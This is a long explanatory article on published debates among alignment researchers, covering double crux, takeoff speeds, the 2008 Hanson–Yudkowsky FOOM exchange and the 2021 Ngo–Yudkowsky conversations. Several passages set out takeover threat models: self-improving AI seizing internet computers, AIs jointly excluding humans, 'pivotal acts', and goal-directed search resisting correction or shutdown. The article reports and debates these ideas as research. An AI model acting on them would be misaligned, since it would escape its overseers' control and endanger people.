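# Published debates among AI alignment researchers and what they revealed

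## Cruxes, and why researchers' disagreements went unwritten

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend, even when the systems become more capable than those people. For almost two decades, senior researchers in the field have disagreed about how fast AI will advance once it nears human ability and how hard it will be to make safe. Much of the argument took place in offices, at retreats and in comments on shared drafts. The public part began with a 2008 exchange between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky and continued in chat logs, podcasts and live debates up to August 2026.

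The same few people recur in these records. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who expects AI to grow gradually, across many firms. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and expects an abrupt and probably fatal transition. Nate Soares, who has led MIRI, shares most of that outlook. Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, took over from Hanson as the leading gradualist. He still put the chance of a fast transition at about a third, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Richard Ngo has worked on AI safety and governance at DeepMind and OpenAI. Rohin Shah, who moved from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley to DeepMind, trusts ordinary machine-learning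 research more than MIRI does. Geoffrey Irving, who has led research at the UK AI Security Institute, works on scalable oversight, which aims to let people judge AI work they could not check unaided.

### The vocabulary of takeoff

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do anything humans can do. Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains this with a coding assistant that does 1 percent of the work of creating the next AI. Later assistants might do 5 percent, then 50. An AGI would by definition do all of it, and would work faster than people and in millions of copies.

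The loop could stay almost invisible for a long time because most of the acceleration comes when AI does nearly all of the research. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the research instantly while people do the rest at their old pace. Research then runs 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast, which is 1.01 times at a share of 1 percent, twice at 50 percent, and a hundred times at 99 percent. How sudden the acceleration feels depends on how quickly AI takes over the last few percent.

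Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A takeoff is hard if it is abrupt, and soft or gradual if it spreads over years of visible growth. Many writers say "fast" and "slow" instead, which has caused confusion because they define those words differently. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale, on which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano proposed a test based on economic statistics, in which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent today. Christiano's "slow" is very fast by ordinary standards, and would probably count as moderate on Bostrom's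 scale.

Slow takeoff, in Christiano's sense, also means more upheaval early on, so a reader who takes "slow" to mean "later" or "milder" gets his position backwards. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anybody builds the real thing, and that this earlier version will already transform the world.

Economic output may be a poor measure of takeoff speed. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. If the AI part starts tiny and grows steadily faster than the rest, total output hardly moves until AI is close to dominating it, so a takeoff that engineers had watched for years would look sudden in the growth figures. Members of an online reading group thought Christiano's essay conflated the length of the takeoff in clock time, the smoothness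 of progress around the human level, and locality, meaning whether one project pulls far ahead of all the others. A person could expect a smooth takeoff that lasts three months, or a jerky one in which no project gets far ahead.

### Crux and double crux

Alignment researchers use the word "crux" for a belief that, if it changed, would also change a person's view on the disputed question. The term comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that ran workshops on reasoning, and in particular from its instructor Duncan Sabien. *Double Crux*, his chapter in CFAR's handbook, gives the example of somebody who favours school dress codes because she thinks they reduce distraction and soften class divisions. If she saw good evidence that dress codes do neither, she might well stop supporting them. In that case, her crux was the belief that they do at least one of the two. If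 she still supported them, she would have discovered that she had other reasons, which she had never stated.

A double crux is a belief that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. CFAR illustrates it with school uniforms. Let A be "pupils should wear uniforms" and B be "uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes". One person believes both statements and the other believes neither. The first would give up A on learning that B is false, and the second would accept A on learning that B is true. Since they agree that A depends on B, they can replace their policy dispute with a question about how children treat each other, which somebody could study. If the second person had opposed uniforms because of their price, B would have been a crux only for the first, and proving B would not have changed the second person's mind.

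CFAR used the same name for a procedure for finding such a belief. Sabien (2017) described it in *Double crux* for readers of LessWrong, the forum where much of the alignment debate has taken place. The two people pick a disagreement and operationalise it, restating it as a question with a date and a test that both accept, or at least as a specific case. Each lists the beliefs that, if overturned, would change their mind, and they compare the lists. They then imagine the candidate belief settled each way and check whether their view would change. If it would not, they start again. Sabien credited several colleagues, among them Julia Galef, Andrew Critch, Eli Tyre and Anna Salamon, with experiments on the method, but according to the handbook nobody had yet studied it formally.

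One reader suspected that searching for a crux did little by itself, and that the method helped by giving two people something to do other than try to win. Another described an argument among practitioners that resembled people who knew no surgery disputing whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. They searched their own minds for testable beliefs when they should have opened a textbook. This second objection applies less to the takeoff debate, because there is no textbook on takeoff. The method also works best when a position depends on a single belief. CFAR recognized that someone might have about eight supporting beliefs, any five of which would be enough, and advised that person to say so and continue as best they could.

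Disagreements about takeoff sometimes have a crux that fits in a sentence, though few researchers stated theirs as clearly as one commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. The commenter cited Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the part of a job one cannot speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest (the same arithmetic as 1/(1 − *s*) above). The commenter thought this limit severely reduced what people and AI could gain by working together, and added that without this belief a slow takeoff would seem likely. Anyone who wanted to change the commenter's mind therefore knew which belief to challenge first.

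### The rebuttals nobody had written

In early 2018 Christiano and AI Impacts each published a case against the standard arguments for a fast takeoff. In April 2019 a LessWrong user asked where the replies were, having found none longer than a comment from an established researcher. The user wondered whether the debate was over, nobody had had time to reply, or the subject was too hard to explain. The user also thought it less likely that the proponents of fast takeoff were right the longer no response came.

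Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that the organization had been silent because it was trying to spend as little of its researchers' time as possible on anything but its own technical work, and because its views on takeoff had "a lot of pieces to articulate". He said the silence did not mean that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues now agreed with Christiano or thought the matter unimportant. He hoped for a fuller reply before long and did not want other people to stop working on the question while they waited. The substantive answer came only with the chat logs that MIRI published in 2021.

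Researchers had to choose their projects in the meantime. One wrote in the 2019 thread that most of their work now assumed continuous takeoff, since they had no detailed model of their own that predicted a fast one. They had not fully accepted the arguments for gradual takeoff, because they knew that many people still disagreed, but they had nothing from the other side to build on. The lack of a written argument for fast takeoff had affected the direction of research, whether or not the argument was good.

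MIRI had made only short comments public by then. The year before, Bensinger had posted *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, which contained Yudkowsky's first reactions to the AI Impacts piece and part of a conversation with Soares. Yudkowsky welcomed the piece but found many of its steps too compressed to judge. He could not tell, for example, whether it used average rates of technological progress as evidence about how research turns effort into results, or only as a reason to demand stronger proof from the other side.

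Soares had a more basic complaint, that people usually attached the word "discontinuity" to misreadings of his position. He did think that self-rewriting systems would probably improve in leaps, but that was beside his main point. He expected different teams to build AI in different ways, and some of the resulting systems to improve along very steep curves soon after they first worked, as a search engine goes quickly from useless to useful. His example was DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its designers had rebuilt the architecture of the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, rather than just training it further, and the new system learned along a steeper curve. He saw the real disagreement as whether early AGI would improve mainly through existing systems moving up their curves or through new systems arriving on steeper ones.

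Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that by "discontinuity" she had usually meant one system doing much better than the one before it, which is close to what Soares was describing. The two sides had been using the same word for different things. Readers of the public essays could not have noticed, because Soares had explained himself in a private conversation that a colleague happened to write up.

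Others tried to supply the missing case. One contributor to the 2019 thread, who disclaimed any expertise on takeoff, suggested that learning how to learn might have a threshold. Many copies of a 12-year-old with a thousand years to study the internet would probably produce nothing useful, while copies of a 19-year-old might, and the contributor doubted that the change between the two ages had to be gradual. The contributor also asked readers who found this sketch unconvincing not to move further towards soft takeoff because of it. That was sensible, since a bystander's weak argument is poor evidence about the strength of an argument MIRI had not shared.

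### Why they talked and did not write

All this time, researchers were arguing with each other in private. *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs*, another LessWrong question, reported that draft articles on AI safety often drew about ten times as many comments in private as a typical post on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for specialists. Some of the most active commenters almost never posted in public. Many of their points never appeared in the published articles because the draft's author disagreed with them or had no room.

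Shah gave the clearest account of how private discussion saved time. In *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, a thread about why alignment researchers avoided the two forums, he described moving an argument with a researcher who posts as TurnTrout from public comments to private messages. He estimated that they reached the same level of shared understanding about five times faster. Quick replies helped most, but he could also state claims without justifying them and explain only those they disagreed on. In public, he would have had to defend every step because different readers might object to different steps.

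Another participant in the thread regretted that researchers typically do not post such chats. Outsiders could not follow along and reach a similar understanding, ask questions, learn how to conduct a good discussion, or spot errors that both sides were making. The last loss is the most serious, because two people who share a mistaken premise have no reason to argue about it. But posting the raw text would not always have helped. Shah doubted that he would understand the TurnTrout exchange if he reread it two months later, and he had published a shorter, clearer restatement instead.

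The most common explanation was the effort and risk of writing in public. Lukas Gloor estimated in the Google Docs thread that polishing a comment for the public took him three to five times as long, which often removed the wish to comment. Raemon, of the LessWrong team, pointed to researchers who must protect an employer's reputation or who handle information that could do harm. He also described the tedium of answering a critic on a point already argued ten times with other people. A user called Thrasymachus preferred to make his mistakes where nobody could take screenshots of them, and thought it was good for the field that chosen critics saw early drafts and the public saw finished work. He suggested that people could adapt their private comments for publication, but Raemon answered that in practice they don't.

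Researchers may have settled some questions too quickly in private. One commenter in *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* observed that in conversation a confused person can easily be convincing, even to themselves, and that writing a thought down gives them time to find out whether it is stupid. All of this testimony about why researchers don't post comes from people who were willing to post on a forum. The person who started the thread had met the absent researchers at a retreat but had not had a chance to ask them, and was guessing at their motives.

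Easier writing would have helped with only some of the missing premises. Soares could state his view of steep learning curves in a paragraph once somebody asked, and the public lacked it only because nobody had written it down. Other premises are hard to state even for the people who hold them. Sabien warned that some people who look for their cruxes find only that the position feels fundamental and that they cannot break it into parts. Shah had similar trouble describing other people's premises. He said that most people on the forums worked from a set of assumptions that he did not share and could not easily describe. He called it "viewpoint X" and listed features he associated with it, such as a focus on extremely superintelligent systems and on utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes), and a preference for exact precision over robustness to errors. He did not reject all of these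 features, and he declined to call the list a definition.

He had already tried to bridge the gap in writing. The first two chapters of his *Value Learning* sequence were meant to lead readers with viewpoint X to the third, which held the view he wanted to convey. The third chapter got fewer upvotes than most of what came before it. Christiano, considering much the same divide, wrote in 2018 that he did not feel he really understood the case for fast takeoff. Both men wrote well and had plenty to read, but they lacked an opponent who would answer at once, say which step had failed, and try a different explanation.

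## Hanson and Yudkowsky on the intelligence explosion, 2008

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for about a month on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, about whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. They had already clashed there in June and discussed the question at a conference in Oxford. Hanson opened the main exchange on 12 November, and the two mostly took turns. Carl Shulman, who later joined the 2021 conversations, and the economist James Miller contributed guest posts. MIRI collected the posts in an ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

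After the posts, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, according to LessWrong's reference page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The ebook of the same title added a transcript of that debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report by Yudkowsky. Hanson wrote another post in 2014. In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go without studying human games, as evidence for his side.

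Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on a good deal, as Hanson explained in *Setting the Stage*. Both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its effects would be almost unprecedented, and that somebody should work on making it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

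### Hanson's case for shared growth

Hanson expected enormous change too. He counted perhaps four times when growth on Earth had jumped to a faster rate: with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He estimated from the timing and size of these jumps that another could well come within a century. It would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every week to month. Yudkowsky noted that most critics of his scenario objected to its speed, while Hanson objected to the idea that it would be local, with one project getting far ahead of the others.

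Hanson's opening posts described an imaginary company, UberTool, that secretly uses its own tools to improve those tools until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much. In *Friendly Teams* he argued that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should succeed where UberTool would not.

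He also listed conditions that widen or narrow the winner's lead in a technological race. The lead is smaller when information leaks between competitors, when they share standards and when they need each other's products. The first form of life seems to have wiped out every rival, and humans left chimpanzees far behind, because almost no useful knowledge passed between them and their rivals. Farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them. Hanson expected AI developers to resemble the industrialists.

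Hanson thought that the first machine minds would probably be whole-brain emulations, which are scans of human brains run as software, and that they were two to six decades away. *Emulations Go Foom* works through the economics. Investors would hold back while a 1 percent chance of success cost a trillion dollars, but dozens of groups would try once it cost less than a billion. He could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so rivals could soon copy a method that worked, and the leader would be little more than a year ahead. The leader would then have to cut costs, satisfy regulators and find customers. The revenue would tempt it to start selling early, even at the risk of more leaks.

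Shulman answered that copying would remove one of the ordinary limits on a leader, because a project could scan a few loyal experts and run millions of copies that all began with the same aims. It could test copies to destruction and restore an earlier version whenever copies became less loyal. A government with such a workforce could secure itself against revolt and then extend its control to the rest of the planet. Hanson replied that firms would choose whom to scan based on sanity and earning power, and that even twins fight and ideologues split into factions. Shulman very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave the technology to a private firm. Hanson's conclusion depended on the political assumption that the first emulations would enter a market much like today's, and Shulman could dispute that while assuming very little recursive self-improvement.

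### Yudkowsky's case for a local explosion

Yudkowsky reasoned from what he called optimization, the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Almost no random arrangement of a car's parts would carry a passenger, so whatever produces cars must be a powerful optimizer. Natural selection and human thought both have this power. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* argues that, through almost all of history, the optimizing process stayed nearly fixed while its products accumulated. Cats evolved without changing how evolution works, and people still think with the same kind of brain as the first farmers, even after inventing science. A few inventions did change the process, such as sex, which altered how natural selection works, and he thought everything went faster after each one.

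Yudkowsky next inferred that the search for better minds has no sharply diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. If improvements became much rarer as minds got better, evolution should have slowed sharply on the way to humans, and he saw no sign of that. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and building it does not seem to take a thousand times as many genes as building a chimpanzee's. He took this as evidence about the search itself because evolution works without insight, trying only small variations on what already exists.

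An AI that could rewrite its own thinking would use its abilities to improve those same abilities. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to slightly less than one further neutron on average and grows if it leads to slightly more. Programs below the threshold soon stop improving. A compiler, which makes other programs run faster, can speed up its own code, but only once. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built to revise its own rules of thumb, improved itself a little and then stopped. Human programmers would therefore have to improve an AI until it reached the threshold. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky expected the rise beyond that point to take weeks or hours.

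The gains would stay with that one AI because nobody can rewrite human brains in the same way. It could also take over large numbers of poorly defended computers on the internet. Yudkowsky later allowed for a slower rise, writing in *What I Think, If Not Why* that his argument would still hold if it took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI were visible after the first year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but not unprecedented.

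Hanson had tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history in June. He reasoned that if changes to the optimizing process matter most, the largest accelerations should coincide with them. Yet the arrivals of humans, farming and industry seemed to have sped up growth by similar factors. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote hardly helped farmers. Yudkowsky said that Hanson had read too much into his account, because an ordinary innovation can also have huge effects if it opens the way to many others. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect a future change of this kind to cause an acceleration if past ones had no clear relation to accelerations. Yudkowsky answered that an AI redesigning itself would be a far more complete loop than any before it. That may be true, but it also means the historical record cannot directly support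 his prediction.

### A toy model of returns

A toy model, which comes from neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky, shows how the rate of return affects an AI's growth. Let *I* be the AI's intelligence on an arbitrary scale, starting at 1, and let it grow according to d*I*/d*t* = *I*^*k*, with time in years. The exponent *k* measures how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. The solution is (1 + *t*/2)² when *k* is 0.5, e^*t* when *k* is 1, and 1/(1 − *t*) when *k* is 2.

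| Years | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |

When *k* is 2, the curve goes to infinity at the end of the first year. No real system can do that, so the equation must stop applying before then, for instance when the AI reaches the limits of its hardware. After six months the three systems are still close together, so someone who had seen only that period could hardly tell which curve a system was following.

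Yudkowsky illustrated the same loop with a bond. An owner who spends the interest has collected $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three, while an owner who reinvests it gets compound growth. He expressed this change by replacing *y* = *f*(*t*) with d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*). He thought that a complicated chain of such equations, fed back into itself, would either flatten out or blow up, though he did not think anyone could solve them to describe a real AI. A gradual takeoff would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns", and he called this narrow range of possibilities a keyhole.

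The keyhole looks wider than that in the toy model. With *k* at 0.9, the AI becomes about a thousand times as capable over ten years. With *k* at 1.1, it becomes that capable in five years, and its capability goes to infinity in the tenth. People would see years of growth in either case, although a higher starting speed would shorten all the times in proportion. The model shows that the keyhole's width depends on quantities neither man could measure, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he had in mind several linked processes and not a single equation.

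*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the technical report in the ebook, takes up this question. Yudkowsky called the central issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra ability an AI gains by using its ability to improve itself. He proposed that each side write down the return curves it believed in, so that people could check which ones were inconsistent with history. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström found that the report repeated many of the blog arguments but put them more rigorously and systematically, and added quite a few new insights.

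Hanson objected to this kind of model, whatever the value of *k*. In a real economy, dozens of things improve together and many of them speed each other up, yet the total usually grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone can build a model in which growth becomes infinite by including only two of those things and leaving out the others, along with diminishing returns. Hanson would accept a FOOM only if the feedback loop were much stronger than everything that damps it.

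Häggström made a similar argument about Engelbart's case. A word processor helps researchers write, and so helps them a little to design a better one, but writing may take up only 2 percent of research, so after a few rounds of improvement there is almost nothing left to gain. An AI's internal thinking might make up 90 percent of its research, but by Amdahl's law the remaining 10 percent, such as outside logistics, would still limit the gain to a factor of ten. An AI might find ways to speed up the logistics too, but Häggström wondered why the same could not be said of word processing. He was unsure how conclusively Yudkowsky had answered.

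### Whose abstractions to trust

The two men spent much of the debate on how to reason about something that has never happened. Hanson relied on concepts from research on economic growth, which thousands of specialists had tested over decades. He complained that few other analysts had adopted the concepts Yudkowsky had developed himself.

Yudkowsky set out his own method in *The Weak Inside View*. When every part of a system is predictable, people can calculate a result nobody has seen before, such as the path of a moon rocket. Planners of familiar kinds of project are usually too optimistic, so it is safer to assume that a project will go as similar ones did. But he thought past cases mislead when something new changes the causes behind them. Moore's law, the steady growth of computing power, had held while human engineers designed the chips. If the engineers thought a million times faster,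 progress ought to speed up, even if nobody could say by how much.

Hanson rejected the choice between analogies and causes, arguing that the useful way to classify something depends on the purpose. People classify a hammer by weight when they carry it, by price when they trade it and by colour when they hang it on a wall. He thought economists' concepts suited the question of how a whole system grows. Yudkowsky objected that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one heading already assumed most of Hanson's conclusion. Hanson himself gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series of growth jumps would not continue roughly as before.

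Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson applied his standard evenly. He had written a simple model in which researchers run on the computers they design, so progress accelerates as the computers improve. He compared it with Hanson's paper on economic growth with machine intelligence. Both models described worlds that nobody had observed, and Yudkowsky thought his own used less new mathematics. Hanson said that growth economists could judge which was better tested, but most readers could not. They discussed asking one. Yudkowsky suggested Miller, but Hanson preferred his colleague Garrett Jones, who had already seen and liked Hanson's paper. Yudkowsky said he would be interested in Jones's reply, but he found it hard to defer to a profession whose only experience was with human beings.

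Hanson answered in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* that the agents in economic models are too simplified to be identifiable as people or machines. A better brain design could enter such a model as a part that firms buy and sell. The two men had been arguing about how easy such parts are to improve and how much difference they make. Hanson's defence of economic models is fair, but it implies that the models need an answer to this disputed question before they can forecast anything.

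Häggström described Hanson as extrapolating from trends and Yudkowsky as combining mechanisms to deduce things not yet seen. He thought Hanson had too few growth jumps to extrapolate from and too little explanation of why the pattern should continue. When accused of predicting something unprecedented, Yudkowsky had listed earlier unprecedented events, which reminded Häggström uncomfortably of cranks who compare themselves to Galileo. Overall, he found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing but did not claim to know who was right.

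### Where each man located the disagreement

By early December both were tired and began to look for the source of their dispute. In *Wrapping Up* Hanson identified it as locality, which he traced to the difference between a mind's architecture and its content. Architecture is the small number of basic design features that everything else depends on, and content is the mass of separate skills and facts. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, developers can trade it and keep pace with one another. A project can leap ahead only if architecture matters a great deal and somebody quickly finds many powerful improvements to it. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a million times, but Hanson thought even this was nowhere near enough to take over the world.

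The next day, in *True Sources of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had been asking himself nearly the same question, how much of the AI problem reduces to large insights and how much is unavoidable detail. But he traced the disagreement to Hanson's forecasts, which he said contained many black boxes that behaved like people and were merely cheaper to make. Yudkowsky wanted to ask what would happen if the mind inside the box were larger, faster or better designed. He argued that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human, and that ten thousand researchers working for a year cannot do what a hundred can do in a century.

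Hanson objected in *What Core Argument?* that, by his estimate, Yudkowsky's AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, far more than almost any specialist would predict. Yudkowsky replied that he instead imagined some years of human work to bring the AI to the critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it had nanotechnology, and further growth after that. He added that human thinking has many visible flaws, and that correcting them would be enough to get well past the human level. Hanson answered that someone can notice that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to build a car.

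The question about architecture was probably a crux for Hanson, who asked what evidence there was for a dense series of architectural insights. It is less clear that it was one for Yudkowsky, so it may not have been the double crux it appears to be. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* he gave three reasons to expect a hard takeoff: the feedback loop, the steep gain in ability between chimpanzees and humans, and the chance that an AI could suddenly acquire a thousand times as much hardware. He thought any one of them might be enough, so an opponent who won the argument about architecture would still have had to answer the one about hardware.

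The debate also revealed, almost by accident, a disagreement about how AIs as a group would treat people. Yudkowsky remarked that even if no AI pulled ahead of the others, AIs as a group would pull ahead of people and could easily agree to cut humans out of the legal system. Hanson believed that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to endanger those institutions by exterminating people. So even if the two had agreed about locality, they would still have disagreed about whether humanity would survive.

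They also discussed why they had not converged. A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann holds that two ideally rational people cannot keep disagreeing once each knows of the other's disagreement. *The Mechanics of Disagreement* illustrates this with a fair coin that has already landed. Suppose Anna has evidence favouring heads by 4 to 1 and tells Ben that heads is 80 percent likely. Ben replies that heads is 25 percent likely (odds of 1 to 3). If he trusts her completely, his own evidence must favour tails by 12 to 1, and Anna should adopt his figure. If he counted her evidence at only 2 to 1, his own favours tails by just 6 to 1. To use his answer, Anna has to know how far he trusts her. Yudkowsky expected such arguments about trust to end in psychoanalysis and noise. Häggström raised the simpler problem that Aumann's theorem assumes both people had the same beliefs before seeing any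 evidence.

Neither man changed his position much. Hanson agreed that innovations that improve innovation itself may have larger effects on average than others, and he approved of somebody working on friendly AI even if the scenario was unlikely. He objected that people who overestimated the scenario's likelihood would neglect other problems. Yudkowsky clarified his claims about speed but kept his conclusion.

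### How the debate looks after GPT-3

Thirteen years later, Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the debate in the first of the conversations MIRI published. Yudkowsky claimed that Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many domains, with little carrying over between them, and so had not expected a system like GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained on a huge quantity of text. Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson that people can design cars even though no part of the brain evolved for it, as a hint that there are general methods of thought. He thought reality had turned out "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", because GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and generalized more than he had argued for. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence for Yudkowsky's position over Hanson's, but thought it also counted against another of Yudkowsky's beliefs, since it could reason about many things without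 pursuing goals of its own.

The 2008 posts support part of this account. In *I Heart Cyc*, Hanson defended Lenat's later project, Cyc, whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand, hoping it would eventually know enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson found it plausible that AI learned slowly mainly because it knew so little. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot mattered as much as Lenat believed. OpenAI built GPT-3 without importing it, by applying a general learning method to ordinary text. Yudkowsky had said that nobody could get knowledge into a computer the way Cyc tried to. Hanson's guess that brain emulations would come first also looks poor, since language models are in wide use and nobody has emulated a human brain.

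But Hanson's wider claim, that most of a mind's power comes from its content, fared better. GPT-3 got its abilities by absorbing an enormous amount of human writing, and Yudkowsky himself described it in 2021 as a mass of memorized shallow patterns. In 2008 he had written that intelligence was mostly architecture and that architecture was mostly deep insight, but language models depended little on the deep understanding of intelligence he had thought AI needed. Hanson had suggested that answering encyclopedia questions might be the best weak ability to build first, because nobody knew which weak abilities would lead to stronger ones.

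Yudkowsky conceded some of this in September 2021. He wrote that deep learning had scaled and generalized much earlier and faster than he had argued to Hanson, and he took this as a reminder that events can be more extreme than the part of his case he felt sure of. The error concerned more than speed, however. If a simple design and a lot of text and hardware are enough for general ability, a project needs money more than secret insights, and rivals can copy what works. Hanson had predicted close competition for much the same reasons. GPT-3 is therefore evidence against him on how AI would learn, but it leaves open whether one project could get far ahead of the rest.

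Hanson did not accept that events had proved him wrong, and in 2024 he again argued against FOOM in a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira. In 2008 he had commented on Yudkowsky's post *Disappointment in the Future*, which listed Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. To score them properly, he asked for a probability on each prediction and somebody else's forecast of the same events. Their own debate came closest to this in *Setting the Stage*, where Hanson compared their odds on the sudden rise of a single hand-coded AI. He gave his own odds and estimated Yudkowsky's, but attached no date to either.

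## Ngo and Yudkowsky on how hard alignment is, 2021

In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky met on the chat service Discord to find out why Yudkowsky thought alignment was much harder than Ngo did. MIRI had set up the channels, and Soares moderated. They talked by text for up to about four hours a day on 5, 8 and 14 September, while other researchers read along and sometimes commented. Between conversations, Ngo and Soares summarised the discussion in shared documents, where Yudkowsky could object to the wording.

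MIRI began publishing the logs that November, describing them as "deliberately highly unedited and raw" (MIRI, 2021). *2021 MIRI Conversations* (Bensinger, 2021) presents them in chronological order. MIRI fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, moved some messages for clarity, and left out the names of people who did not want to appear. Because the editing was light, readers could see misunderstandings that an essay would have hidden.

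When Yudkowsky reread the first log, he noticed that he had come with hypotheses about Ngo's main sticking point, while Ngo had come with questions. In a note of 6 November, he wrote that this made him look evasive, because he often pursued the suspected sticking point first and answered the question later. He thought it would have looked better if both had begun by stating their positions. He also asked readers not to present any one of his arguments as the main one.

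### The argument from pivotal acts

Ngo began by agreeing that it would be very difficult for people to align arbitrarily capable AIs. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky partly because he expected AIs to be doing most of the work by then. Yudkowsky's answer has roughly five steps, but he gave it in pieces over several hours, and neither he nor Ngo laid it out in one place.

1. When AGI becomes possible, a few groups will have it to themselves for between three months and two years, and only if much else goes well. After that, too many groups will have it, and one of them will scale it up until it destroys the world.
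2. Somebody must therefore use an early AGI to perform a pivotal act, an action that prevents any later AI from destroying the world.
3. Such an act requires abilities well beyond those of people. Otherwise people could perform it now, and Yudkowsky knew of no act like that.
4. To have those abilities, an AI must search over possible courses of events and output the ones that score high. Yudkowsky called any process that does this consequentialism, whatever it consists of. (The ethical theory of the same name is something else.)
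5. A search that can get past all the other obstacles to its target will, by default, also get past people who try to redirect it or switch it off. It will lack corrigibility, the property that lets operators correct an AI or shut it down without resistance.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act was to build self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip on which most AI runs. He used it to show how much power such an act would need and how politically unacceptable it would be, and was not proposing to do it. He had another act in mind for which he thought an AI would be easier to align, but it was also politically unacceptable. He did not name it, so readers could not check whether it needed as dangerous an AI as his example did.

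Yudkowsky did not consider failure inevitable. He said a textbook from a hundred years in the future would contain simple methods that work, and that people who had it could even build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. He thought the danger came from having to succeed on the first attempt, in a short time and without the textbook. When Ngo summarized him as saying that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", he objected that this amounted to lying down and dying. Ngo then reworded the claim to be about the current trajectory.

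Ngo also had doubts about the early steps, and remarked that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default". He suggested two milder acts. AI might help monitor AGI projects well enough for the United States and China to work together without fearing a secret race, or it might produce evidence of danger that persuaded world leaders to slow down. Yudkowsky thought that governments would never accept strict enough monitoring, and that an AI able to persuade leaders would be a superhuman manipulator, about the worst kind of AI to have to align. Ngo felt less expert on geopolitics and more cautious about discussing it in public, so he accepted the framing for the sake of argument. Most of the conversation therefore concerned steps 4 and 5, even though they depend on accepting step 1.

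### Red cars, blue cars and lasers

Ngo asked why an AI could not be excellent at solving intellectual problems but poor at taking over the world. Yudkowsky compared this to asking for an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Those two tasks have so much in common, he argued, that gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by small corrections, would produce an AI that could do both. Somebody might build one that drove only red cars, but that would take extra work. The analogy makes his claim clear but gives little reason to believe it, because Ngo was asking whether solving intellectual problems and taking over the world are that similar.

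Yudkowsky also had trouble conveying how widely he applied the word "consequentialism". He described a time machine that does not think but outputs whatever actions will lead to more paperclips. The machine would be dangerous because killing its operators would lead to more paperclips, whether or not anything had thought of the idea. He called a cat a baby consequentialist because it catches mice in many different situations. No single part of the cat's brain has to contain the search, because evolution and past failures have adjusted the parts to work towards the same result.

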